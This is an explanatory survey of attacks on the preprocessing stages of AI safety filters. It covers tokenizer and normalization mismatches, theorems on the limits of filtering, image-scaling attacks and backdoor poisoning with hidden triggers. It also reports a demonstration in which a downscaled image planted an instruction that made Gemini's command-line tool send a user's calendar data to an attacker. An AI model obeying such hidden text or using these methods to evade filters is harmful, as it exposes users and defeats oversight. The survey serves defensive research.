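# Attacks on the preprocessing stages of layered AI safety filters

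## What a layered safety filter does before it classifies anything

A layered safety filter is a set of automatic checks around an AI model. Each check, or filter, is a classifier, small or large, that decides whether an input may reach the model or an answer may reach the user. Companies that sell access to language models run these filters because safety training makes a model likely, but not certain, to refuse a harmful request. The filters and the model that answers the user, called the target model, together form a layered pipeline.

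A filter almost never processes a message or photograph in the form the user sent. Ordinary software first converts text to a standard encoding, guesses its language, splits it into units called tokens, and shrinks images. Programmers wrote these preprocessing stages mostly for speed and compatibility. The stages make no safety decisions, but they determine what input the filter receives. Attackers who target preprocessing exploit the differences between this input and the original, which can cause a filter to misclassify what the user sent even when it classifies the input it received correctly.

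Such an attacker is usually trying to get a jailbreak or a prompt injection past the filter. A jailbreak is an input, normally written by the user, that is meant to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, usually someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, to override those of the user or developer. *Prompt-Guard-86M*, Meta's 2024 model card for an early filter, gives the mild example of a website with a planted request that any AI reading it recommend one product over all others.

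### Why developers add filters

Filters cost less to run than the model they protect. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built an open pipeline to study such systems and required every filter to be smaller than the target model. They expect most real deployments to do the same to limit cost and delay. Meta's first Prompt Guard was small enough to run without a graphics processor, with 86 million parameters in its main network and another 192 million for its vocabulary. The two sizes of its successor take 92.4 and 19.3 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an Nvidia A100, according to Meta figures cited in *Exstill* (2026), a chip company's technical report.

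A developer can also change a filter without changing the model behind it. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with filters that blocked almost every biology question and sent the blocked questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company then rewrote the rules defining what the biology filter should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the filter. In its tests, these fallbacks dropped by about 85%. OpenAI has gone further with Safety Reasoner, an internal language model that reasons from a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that updating the policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that such reasoning can be slow and expensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples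 can still do better.

### The threshold rule

McKenzie and colleagues give the simplest formal picture. Let q be the user's message and m(q) the target model's reply. The input filter assigns the message a score a(q) between 0 and 1, and the output filter assigns the reply a score b(m(q)) on the same scale, with higher scores for more suspicious text. The developer fixes a threshold for each, s and t. The pipeline returns the reply only if

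a(q) < s  and  b(m(q)) < t

and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty message.

Real systems are more complicated than this, mostly in ways that save money. In a cascade, a cheap filter screens everything and passes only the doubtful cases to an expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade in which the cheap filter is a probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers the target model computes internally while it processes text. If the probe's score falls between two thresholds, the case goes to a more expensive language model, so moving the thresholds apart raises the cost. According to *Exstill*, the language model receives about 8% of traffic, and the combination outperforms the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

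Setting a threshold means choosing which mistakes to accept, because a low threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless inputs (false positives). Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls these a "safety margin". It made that margin wider for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters than for earlier models.

Published false positive rates differ enormously. McKenzie and colleagues set their thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high and chose to favour the defender. Meta's first Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless inputs when the jailbreak test data came from the same sources as its training data, 3.9% on unfamiliar English data and 5.3% on a multilingual set. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet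 4.5 flagged 0.05% of real queries. The test sets are too different to rank the systems, but for every million harmless messages, a 15% rate would wrongly block 150,000, a 3.9% rate 39,000 and a 0.05% rate 500. Of these, only the 0.05% rate is practical for a service with many users. Such a service therefore can't counter preprocessing attacks by blocking whatever looks oddly encoded, unless very few honest users send such text.

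In practice, the input filter and the target model each receive the output of their own preprocessing, but the rule uses q for both inputs, as though they were the same.

### A message and a photograph on their way through

Suppose a traveller types "Is the café open on Sunday?" into an assistant. A fairly full pipeline would process the message in the stages below, though some pipelines omit stages or run them in a different order.

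The filter first normalizes the text, which it receives as a string of character codes. The "é" in "café" can be encoded as one code for the accented letter, or as a plain "e" followed by a second code for the accent, so the word can have four codes or five. Both versions look the same on a screen, but a program sees different strings. Normalization rewrites such variants into a single form without changing how the text looks.

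Language identification takes the string and returns a label, here "English", often with a confidence score. It does not change the text. The pipeline may use the label to choose the next component, such as a filter for that language or a translator that runs before an English-only filter.

The tokenizer then converts the string into a list of whole numbers. Each number stands for a token, an entry in a fixed vocabulary that typically holds common words whole and rarer ones in pieces. From this point on, the filter works only with the numbers. Many small filters also limit how many tokens they accept. Prompt Guard's window holds 512, and Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. The question about the café fits easily, and the filter scores it close to zero and lets it through.

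The target model normally can't use the filter's list of numbers, because unless the two share a tokenizer, number 5,000 in one vocabulary and number 5,000 in the other represent unrelated pieces of text. So the pipeline passes on the text, sometimes normalized and sometimes original, and the target model's own tokenizer splits it again. The model also generates its reply as tokens, which software turns back into text for the user. An output filter with a different vocabulary then has to split that text once more. Many output filters run while the model is still generating the reply. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, for example, checks a streamed reply in chunks of 200 tokens by default, as *Exstill* notes.

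The traveller next sends a photograph of the board by the café door, 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. Decoding turns the compressed file into a grid of 12 million pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. Most image classifiers accept far fewer, so the next stage is downscaling, which computes each pixel of a smaller image from some of the original pixels. If the filter takes images of 400 by 300, downscaling leaves 120,000 pixels, each replacing a hundred of the originals. A last step rescales the colour values to the filter's input range and, in many designs, cuts the image into small square patches, which serve the same purpose as tokens in text.

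The target model may well work from a larger copy of the image, say 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, because users expect it to read small print. In that case the café's Sunday opening hours, which are harmless, could be legible to the model but a grey blur to the filter.

### What companies have published about their own systems

Meta's Prompt Guard is the most open of the well-known filters, because anyone can download it and see what its tokenizer does to a given string. The current version, described in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, comes in two sizes. The 86-million-parameter model was trained on attacks in English and other languages, and Meta suggests the 22-million-parameter model for developers who have limited computing power and handle only English. Both models label text "benign" or "malicious", while the first version had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. Meta's *Llama Prompt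 Guard 2 22M* also lists tokenization that resists adversarial attacks among the changes since version 1, which implies that the earlier tokenization needed repair. Meta warned with the first release that attackers could use the public model to construct inputs that mislead it.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a hosted service that receives text from developers through a single interface and looks for attacks by the user and attacks inside documents. Microsoft has renamed the product that includes it, which a notice on *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* now calls Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane. In an early preview, documented in Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the service supported only English and accepted at most 10,000 characters per prompt. In the later *Language support*, Microsoft lists eight languages for which it specifically trained and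 tested its models, including Chinese and Japanese, and warns that quality may vary in the many others the service accepts. The same page discloses one preprocessing stage, automatic language detection, which means developers need not specify the language. It does not explain how detection works or what happens to a message when the service misidentifies its language.

Anthropic has published much more about its classifiers than about the preprocessing that comes before them. Its first generation had one filter for the input and another that saw only the output. The design that Cunningham and colleagues describe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the reply together with the prompt, in two steps. A probe monitors every exchange. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to a second filter, which Anthropic made by further training its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted sum of the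 two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the second filter) then determines the result. The whole system needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the first generation needed. The paper's mathematics represents an exchange as a sequence of tokens, so its account of the probe starts after preprocessing. The design implies that the probe cannot split the text differently from the target model, because it uses that model's internal activations.

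OpenAI combines refusals by the model, automatic monitors around it and later detection of abuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that since GPT-5.6 the monitors have included classifiers that work on the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that it summarizes a longer internal report, from which the company withheld details "potentially useful to attackers". That choice is defensible, but it means that outsiders mostly have to infer preprocessing failures at OpenAI or Anthropic from what gets through, whereas researchers can measure them directly in Prompt Guard.

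### Passing the filter is half of an attack

An attacker must get the exchange past the filters while keeping the request clear enough for the target model to understand it and give a harmful answer. Meta knew its first Prompt Guard could be beaten, but argued that a filter is still worth having because the same input must then defeat both the filter and the model, and elaborate prompts that work on the model tend to be easier for the filter to spot.

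The usual measure, attack success rate, is the share of attempts that succeed, but researchers use it both for evading the filters and for getting a harmful answer from the model. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure the two separately in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. Their pass rate is the share of harmful attempts that neither the input filter nor the output filter detects. Their baseline success rate is the share that draws a harmful answer from the model without filters. They count an attack on the full pipeline as a success only if it evades both filters and the answer is harmful.

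Their results for one automated attack, AutoDAN, show how far these numbers can drift apart. The filter in both cases is OpenAI's moderation service.

| Target model | Attempts that pass both filters | Attempts that draw a harmful answer with no filters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 98% |

Llama's pipeline was much safer than Mistral's, even though its pass rate was higher. An attempt that fails against the bare model is still harmless after it passes the filter, so at most 6% of attempts can have succeeded in full against Llama. Only 2% of attempts fail against the bare Mistral model, so almost every attempt that passed its filter must also have worked, and the full success rate must be between 35% and 37%.

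Part of the reason is that an attempt counts as a pass when the target model refuses it, because the refusal is harmless text that the output filter has no reason to block. A garbled request that the model can't understand also counts as a pass. Success rates measured on the model alone are misleading too. Mistral's 98% is one such rate, and the filters cut it by more than half. OpenAI gives a similar caution about the jailbreak tests in its system card, which measure only one layer because it ran them on GPT-6 Astra without the production safeguards.

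An answer that gets past the filter may still be poor. Cunningham and colleagues studied two attacks that break up a request and disguise the reply, and measured how the disguise affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less. To avoid counting poor answers as successes, McKenzie and colleagues judge each answer against the attacker's original request, not the disguised version, and count only answers that get the highest possible harm score.

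The second condition is often the harder one for attacks on preprocessing to meet. Scrambling a text until a filter no longer recognizes it takes little skill, but the attacker gains nothing if the target model receives the same scrambled text and cannot recover the request either.

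## Why the filter and the model can read the same input differently

An attack on preprocessing works when the filter receives something harmless and the target model receives a request it can understand. A little notation makes this exact. Let x be the message or image as the user sent it, p the filter's preprocessing and q the target model's preprocessing. (In the threshold rule above, q stood for the message itself.) The filter f and the target model m then produce

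verdict = f(p(x))  and  answer = m(q(x)).

Even if the filter never misjudges what it receives, a "safe" verdict guarantees only that p(x), the filter's version of the input, is harmless. The developer needs to know whether q(x), the model's version, is harmless, and the verdict guarantees this only if p(x) and q(x) mean the same thing. Most differences between the two are unimportant. For example, two tokenizers can turn "Is the café open on Sunday?" into completely different lists of numbers that encode the same question. The dangerous inputs are those for which p(x) is harmless and q(x) is not. Testing the filter on its own measures only f(p(x)), so even a perfect score would not reveal these inputs.

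According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems add separate guard models that have no access to the target model's internals. Such a filter has only the preprocessed input, p(x), so it cannot detect when the target model reads the input differently.

### How preprocessing misleads a filter

A filter's preprocessing can discard information that the target model still receives. If a filter converts all text to lower case, "I need help with my Polish" and "I need help with my polish" become the same string, although one is about a language and the other perhaps about a table. A target model that receives the capitals can tell them apart. In symbols, p(x) = p(x′) but q(x) ≠ q(x′), where x and x′ are the two messages, p is the filter's preprocessing and q is the model's. Training cannot teach the filter to treat the messages differently, because it receives the same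 input both times, so the developer has to change p. Shrinking a photograph until its small print disappears loses information in the same way. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) warns of a related risk with tokenizers, where a mismatch between a string and its tokens can hide content from a filter that works on the tokens.

A later step can also reveal content that was not visible when the filter checked the input. Web addresses usually encode accented letters, so "café" becomes "caf%C3%A9". If the filter checks the encoded address and other software then decodes it for the target model, "café" appears only after the check. Similarly, downscaling an image after the check can reveal content that was not visible at full size. In these cases no information is lost before the check, and a developer can often fix the problem by moving the check to after the decoding.

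Finally, preprocessing can give the classifier text in a form it was not trained on. Text copied from a PDF often has words broken at the ends of lines, such as "Sun-" and "day". The filter's tokenizer may split such a word into several short tokens instead of the usual one. *Broken-Token* (2025), a defence paper, uses this effect to detect disguised prompts, because common tokenizers split them into many more, shorter tokens than ordinary text. A small classifier trained mostly on whole words may misjudge the fragments, while a larger target model reads them without trouble. More varied training data can help here, because the filter still receives every letter.

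The unfamiliar form may simply be another language. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), rewording instructions in English hardly changed the verdicts of general-purpose filters. The share of verdicts that flipped was never more than 1.4 percentage points above the control. Translating the same instructions had a larger effect on every filter whose verdicts shifted at all.

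### Precedents in computer security

A parser is a program that works out the structure of its input. Security researchers use the term parser differential when two components "fail to interpret input equivalently" (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, *The Seven Turrets of Babel*). In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) turned the idea into a formal method that gives two parsers for one format the same input and compares the structures they build. These faults are hard to find by inspecting one program at a time because, as Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, each component may look free of bugs on its own.

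The closest precedent for AI filters is the network intrusion detectors of the 1990s. These captured copies of the packets travelling to a computer, put the data back together and searched it for known attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that the detector and the receiving computer could rebuild different data from the same packets. In an "insertion" attack, the detector accepts a packet that the computer rejects, and the extra characters break up the pattern the detector is searching for. In an "evasion" attack, the detector rejects a packet that the computer accepts. If that packet carries the "not" in "the meeting is not cancelled", the detector is left with "the meeting is cancelled". Making a detector stricter about which packets it accepts reduces insertion but makes evasion easier.

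There was also no single correct way to put the packets together. When two fragments overlapped and disagreed, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux and 4.4BSD sometimes let the newer data overwrite it. A detector could not determine what a system had received without identifying its operating system. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial detectors and found all of them vulnerable. A 2015 keynote at the Troopers security conference lists their paper as an early case of a parser differential.

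An AI company is better placed than the makers of those detectors because it usually runs both the filter and the target model, so it can find out exactly what q does. The maker of a downloadable filter such as Prompt Guard is in much the same position as the detector makers, because developers will use the filter with models that have many different tokenizers and input limits.

One case in the survey by Ali and Smith resembles a safety filter even more closely, because one program checked the input and another used it. Android checked app files with a verifier written in Java and unpacked them with a separate extractor written in C++. The verifier misread large values in a length field as negative numbers, so it looked for the app's data in the wrong place. An attacker could therefore supply harmless bytes for the verifier to approve and malicious bytes for the extractor to unpack.

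Programmers have long had a rule against some of these faults. MITRE's *CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that check data before converting it to standard form. In its example, a program that should open files only in one approved folder checks that the file path begins with the folder's name. But a path can contain a symbol that means "go up one level", and when the program later resolves that symbol, the path leads out of the folder. MITRE recommends decoding the input and converting it to standard form before the check, and never decoding the same input twice, because a second decoding could reveal content that the check missed.

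For an AI pipeline, the rule means computing the standard form once and giving it to both the filter and the target model. This works well against content that appears only after the check, but it requires every component to use the same standard form. Even conventional software doesn't always meet this requirement. Ali and Smith trace a 2020 flaw in F5's network equipment to inconsistent normalization of the same web address. The rule also can't restore text that a filter later discards. Two components can receive identical text and still process different amounts of it if one has a 512-token window and the other accepts a whole book.

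For some input formats, a developer can prove that two components will always read an input the same way, but for others no program can settle the question for every pair of parsers. Ali and Smith report that Sassaman and colleagues therefore proposed keeping formats simple enough for such proofs. That advice suits file headers better than chatbot inputs, because ordinary language has no complete formal grammar and there is no agreed test of whether a shrunken photograph still means the same as the original.

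### What a weaker filter must miss

Removing every parser differential would still not make a filter perfect. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argued that filtering a model's output by its meaning can be undecidable, meaning no program can give the right verdict in every case. It concluded that developers should treat filtering as a security problem rather than expect better classifiers to solve it.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that, for a model that can output any finite string, a filter with no misses and no false positives is possible for every decidable policy but for no undecidable one. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would take a harmful action when run is not. For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

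We can learn little from these results about how often a real filter fails. Amer and colleagues note that their theorem implies no minimum average error. They also note that limiting the length of the output removes the obstacle, because a finite set of forbidden answers could in principle go into a lookup table. Real models have such limits, so the more practical question is how much computation a good filter needs. For AI agents that run code, Franco and Gershenson (2026) find in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that safety becomes decidable once memory and running time are finite, but that deciding it is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe that such problems have no efficient general solution.

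*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, a filter that is much faster than the model cannot catch everything the model can decode. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, fixed amount of computation to open, even with many processors working in parallel. Such a puzzle can hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time recovers the request, but the faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

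The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist. The full proof uses a design from 1996, which is secure if nobody can find a shortcut for squaring a number over and over in a certain kind of arithmetic. Cryptographers believe this but have not proved it.
- The filter is much faster than the model. If the model needs roughly t steps per token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. A filter that always took a tenth of the model's time would fall outside it.
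- Innocent prompts are highly varied (in technical terms, they have high entropy), and the filter must let nearly all of them through. Otherwise it could simply block everything.
- The filter's developer can try out prompts on the model during training, but the filter has no full access to the model's internals when it is in use.
- The model is one that the researchers constructed for the proof. It behaves like a normal model on almost all innocent prompts but can also open the puzzles.

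The last assumption has the weakest connection to practice. The theorem shows that unprotectable models exist, but not that any company's current model is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour is contrived, but argue that theoretical flaws in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that used a seemingly far-fetched weakness to steal more than $60 million. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about language models. A milder version of the problem certainly exists. *Broken-Token* notes that models can often interpret ciphers that their guardrails fail to recognize. A developer can train a filter on a known cipher, but the theorem rules out any such remedy for the models it covers.

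Later work has looked for a similar limit in existing models. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, start from the observation that much safety training makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. They then put filters with a fixed budget around several models. The simplest filter drew up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 answers to each prompt and returned the one that a keyword score rated least risky. The share of returned answers that counted as harmful fell as follows:

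| Target model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The levelling off is better evidence of diminishing returns than of the "harm floor" above zero that Dutt and colleagues infer. For the larger model, the rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, and they tested no larger budget. This filter had to return one of the answers it drew, whereas a deployed filter can block them all. Keyword rules, not human judges, determined which answers counted as harmful. The paper only sketches its proofs, and one of its theoretical lower bounds shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows.

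Preprocessing the prompt identically for the filter and the model would not remove the limit that Ball and colleagues proved, because their theorem already gives both the same prompt. In the notation above, p(x) = q(x), and the filter still fails because the model can compute more from that prompt than the filter can. Normalizing the prompt for both is not a general solution either. For filters that rewrite prompts, the same paper shows that if a hidden watermark in a text can survive a given class of edits, then for some models harmful prompts can survive a filter that can make only those edits.

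The remaining options are to give the filter much more computing time or to let it use the model's own computation. Anthropic's probe uses the model's computation, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it may still fail to recognize a hidden request.

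## Image resizing

The proofs above assume that a filter receives the whole input. Image resizing can break that assumption, because some scaling methods use only a small share of an uploaded image's pixels. An attacker who alters just those pixels can control the shrunken image while leaving the original almost unchanged. Researchers can analyse this weakness precisely, since a scaling method is a short, fixed formula.

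### How software shrinks an image

The software computes each pixel of the smaller image as a weighted average of the pixels in a window centred on the matching point in the original. The common methods differ in the width of the window and in the weights.

- Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the single closest pixel.
- Bilinear scaling normally has a window two pixels wide. It averages up to four pixels, and the closer ones count for more.
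- Bicubic scaling normally has a window four pixels wide, which holds up to 16 pixels, and its weights follow a smooth curve.
- Area scaling widens the window to match the reduction and gives every pixel in it the same weight.

The choice of resizing method can completely change the content of an image. For example, a row of alternating black and white pixels looks grey from a distance. Halving its width with nearest-neighbour scaling keeps every second pixel, so the result is solid black or solid white, depending on which pixel the software starts with. Area scaling averages each black pixel with its white neighbour and produces grey.

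Engineers call the false result aliasing. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples can determine a repeating pattern only if each cycle contains at least two of them. Here, a cycle is one black pixel and one white pixel, and nearest-neighbour scaling samples only one pixel from each pair.

### Why some methods ignore most pixels

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced image-scaling attacks to aliasing that the attacker produces on purpose. Their analysis needs two numbers. The scaling ratio β is the width of the original divided by the width of the result, and σ is the width of the window in original pixels. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share r of the original pixels that a method uses has an upper limit:

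r ≤ (σ / β)²

When the right-hand side is greater than 1, neighbouring windows overlap and the method uses some pixels more than once.

Suppose an image shrinks from 896 to 224 pixels a side, so β = 4. Nearest-neighbour scaling has σ = 1 and reads one pixel in 16, or 50,176 of 802,816. The other 752,640 could have any colour without affecting the result. Area scaling has σ = β = 4, so it reads every pixel, and each contributes a sixteenth of one new pixel. The traveller's photograph of the café board shrinks tenfold in each direction, so the differences are even larger. The window widths below are those of OpenCV and TensorFlow, two software libraries that many AI developers use.

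| Method | Window width in pixels | Largest share used, 896 to 224 a side | Largest share used, café photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 4% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 16% |
| Area | same as the ratio | 100% | 100% |

The bilinear and bicubic figures make those methods look better than they are, because pixels near the edge of a window have very little weight. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that at some whole-number ratios, OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect perform nearest-neighbour scaling even if the developer chose another method. Larger uploads make the problem worse, since the share of pixels that affect the result falls with the square of the scaling ratio.

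A method's name does not show whether it is safe. In Pillow, a third popular library, the windows for bilinear and bicubic scaling grow with the ratio. At β = 4, Pillow's bilinear window is eight pixels wide, while OpenCV's is still two. A filter and a target model that both use "bilinear" scaling can therefore produce different images from the same file, which is a parser differential. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method is as vulnerable as those of other libraries.

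A successful attack must produce an image that looks like the harmless original at full size but resembles the attacker's target when shrunk. Quiring and colleagues tested both conditions with photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and VGG19, an image-recognition network that accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels. The shrunken image resembled the target almost every time in all three libraries, except with Pillow's bilinear method, where the success rate was 87%.

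Whether people noticed the attack depended on the library. The 36 people who examined attack images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow missed most of those with a scaling ratio above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted the hidden picture. Pillow's wide windows still let the attacker control the small image, but they force visible changes to the large one. This protects a pipeline only if a person or filter examines the large image.

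### From misread photographs to poisoned training data

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack. The researchers caused obvious misclassifications in commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, although those companies did not disclose their scaling methods or image sizes. The attack works without knowledge of the classifier's design or training data because it changes the picture before any classifier receives it.

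The same trick can hide data poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered examples in a model's training data. Some poisoning installs a backdoor, a small pattern that makes the trained model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern is present. Someone checking the training images might notice a black square in the corner of many of them, so Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, made the square appear only after downscaling. Altering 5% of the training images gave the attacker almost perfect control over the model's answers for images with the square, and hiding the square did not reduce that control.

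They also tried the two detectors that Xiao and colleagues had suggested. Both shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original using summary statistics, such as how many pixels have each brightness. Neither detected the backdoor, because a small square hardly changes the statistics of a whole image.

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reported much better results from three detectors working together. One shrinks and enlarges the image, one applies a filter that exposes the altered pixels, and one looks for the regular pattern that an attack leaves in the image's frequencies. (An image can be described as a sum of waves, and pixels altered at equal distances produce peaks at particular frequencies.) When the developers knew the attack method, the combination was 99.9% accurate, wrongly accepting 0.2% of attack images and rejecting no harmless ones.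 Without that knowledge, it was 99.8% accurate, wrongly accepting 0.3% of attack images and rejecting 0.1% of harmless ones. A check took less than 174 milliseconds on an ordinary PC.

Some of these components did badly in the 2023 study, which compared 19 versions of the detectors on seven combinations of library and scaling method. Half of the test images were attacks, so guessing would score 50%.

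| Detector | Accuracy, whole image replaced | Accuracy, small patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of frequency peaks from predicted positions (new in 2023) | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength of frequencies at predicted positions (new in 2023) | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Patch-by-patch comparison with a repaired image (new in 2023) | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Shrink, enlarge and compare pixels (2020) | 98.5% | 49.7% |
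| Count of frequency peaks anywhere (2020) | 50% | 50% |

The 2020 peak counter failed because ordinary photographs can also have frequency peaks, for example from a car's radiator grille. The newer detectors calculate where the peaks from a scaling attack must lie and ignore any others.

An attacker who knows about these calculations can disguise the peaks. When the attack replaced the whole image, an adaptive version cut the accuracy of the frequency-strength detector from 99.9% to 63.1%, although the attack's success rate also fell, to 83.7%. For small patches, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 48.5% and the attack's success rate did not fall. Detectors that shrink and enlarge the image should be harder to fool, because enlarging uses every pixel of the small version and so preserves whatever appeared there. Quiring, Müller and Rieck confirmed this property in the code of the three libraries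 but did not test it with an adaptive attack.

The error rates are also less reassuring for a large service than for a researcher cleaning a dataset. The detectors in the 2023 study were tuned to flag 1% of harmless images, 20 times the false positive rate Anthropic reported for its production filters. The best detector flagged no harmless images in the final test, but the test included only about 290 of them, so the true rate could still be around 1%.

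### Hidden instructions in commercial assistants

The early attacks replaced one picture with another, usually to mislead a network with a fixed input size. Newer models accept a wider range of sizes, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads. In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* showed that this step could turn a harmless-looking image into a prompt injection. The image contained text that became legible only after downscaling, and the model treated that text as an instruction.

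The security firm demonstrated the attack on several Google products: Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The attack also worked on Genspark, an assistant from another company. The firm first had to identify each system's scaling method, because an image made for one method may not work on another.

In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded an image to the command-line tool, which shrank it without showing a preview. The model followed the hidden text and used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The tool did not require the user's confirmation because Trail of Bits had connected it to Zapier with Zapier's default configuration, which approves every action automatically.

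According to AllMind, a site that publishes market analysis, Google acknowledged the research but disagreed that the problem was a vulnerability in the default product, saying the risk arises only when a user has manually disabled safeguards. Both accounts can be accurate, because the automatic approval was a default of the Zapier connection but an exception to Google's own settings. Google's answer addresses the theft of calendar data, which depended on that approval. It does not explain why a user should see one image while the model receives another, as happened in Vertex AI Studio, where the interface displayed the full-size version.

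Trail of Bits recommended that developers limit the dimensions of uploads instead of downscaling images. If a product must transform an image, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The firm considered the strongest defence to be limits on tool use, so that text inside an image never starts a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

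These demonstrations exploited a difference between the image the user saw and the one the model received. They did not measure evasion of a safety classifier, and the firm gave no success rates. A filter that receives the same shrunken copy as the model may well catch the hidden text, but one that checks the full-size upload gets the version in which the user could not see it. Nobody has published which version the affected products' filters checked, so the demonstrations show that commercial systems have the resizing flaw but not that it defeats their filters.

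The firm's researchers later argued that other transformations carry similar risks. The abstract of their 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, mentions audio processing and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

### An attack that adapts to the model's answers

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) used a program that repeatedly made small changes to an image, choosing each change based on the model's answer to the previous version. They report a success rate of 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for attacks that used fixed images. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's answer, and their tests included no safety filter.

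The experiment was small, with 20 images, one model and 100 trials for each of two search methods. The two methods' results were 87% and 91%, neither of which matches the headline figure of 84.5%. No results table includes the static attacks, so readers cannot check the most important comparison.

A bigger problem is how Zeeshan and Satti judge success. They count a trial as successful if the hidden prompt "or adversarial goal" took effect, but they give no rule for deciding this. Their success rates are identical to their rates of "decision manipulation", which covers any unintended classification or response, so a model that described a slightly noisy photograph differently might count as a success. They report no control trials with unaltered images, and none in which the model received the altered images without downscaling, so resizing may not have caused the changed answers.

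The reported numbers of rounds and model calls are also hard to reconcile. Trials with the simpler search method took 23.4 rounds on average, and each round requires an answer from the model, yet the average trial made only 12.47 calls to it. *Chameleon* describes the alterations as imperceptible, but its evaluation included no human viewers. Quiring and colleagues measured the similarity of two images in decibels, treating more than 25 as a strong match and less than 15 as a failed disguise. The average alterations in *Chameleon* measure roughly 21 and 23 decibels, between those two thresholds.

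The attack may still work as described, but the 84.5% figure should not be used to estimate how often hidden instructions succeed. *Chameleon* proposes comparing an image at several scales as a defence but does not test it.

### Text that emerges at low resolution

Zhao, Ji and colleagues ran a larger and more careful experiment in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026). (VLMs are vision-language models, which accept both images and text.) They trained an image generator to embed short instructions in busy scenes, such as dense foliage or woven fabric, so that a model would miss the text at 512 pixels a side but read it at 64.

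This attack works even when the scaling method uses every pixel, unlike the one Quiring and colleagues analysed. The letters are a coarse pattern of light and dark spread over many pixels, and fine texture makes them hard to notice at full size. Shrinking the image averages the texture away and leaves the letters, much as the face in a portrait made of hundreds of tiny photographs is easiest to recognize from across the room.

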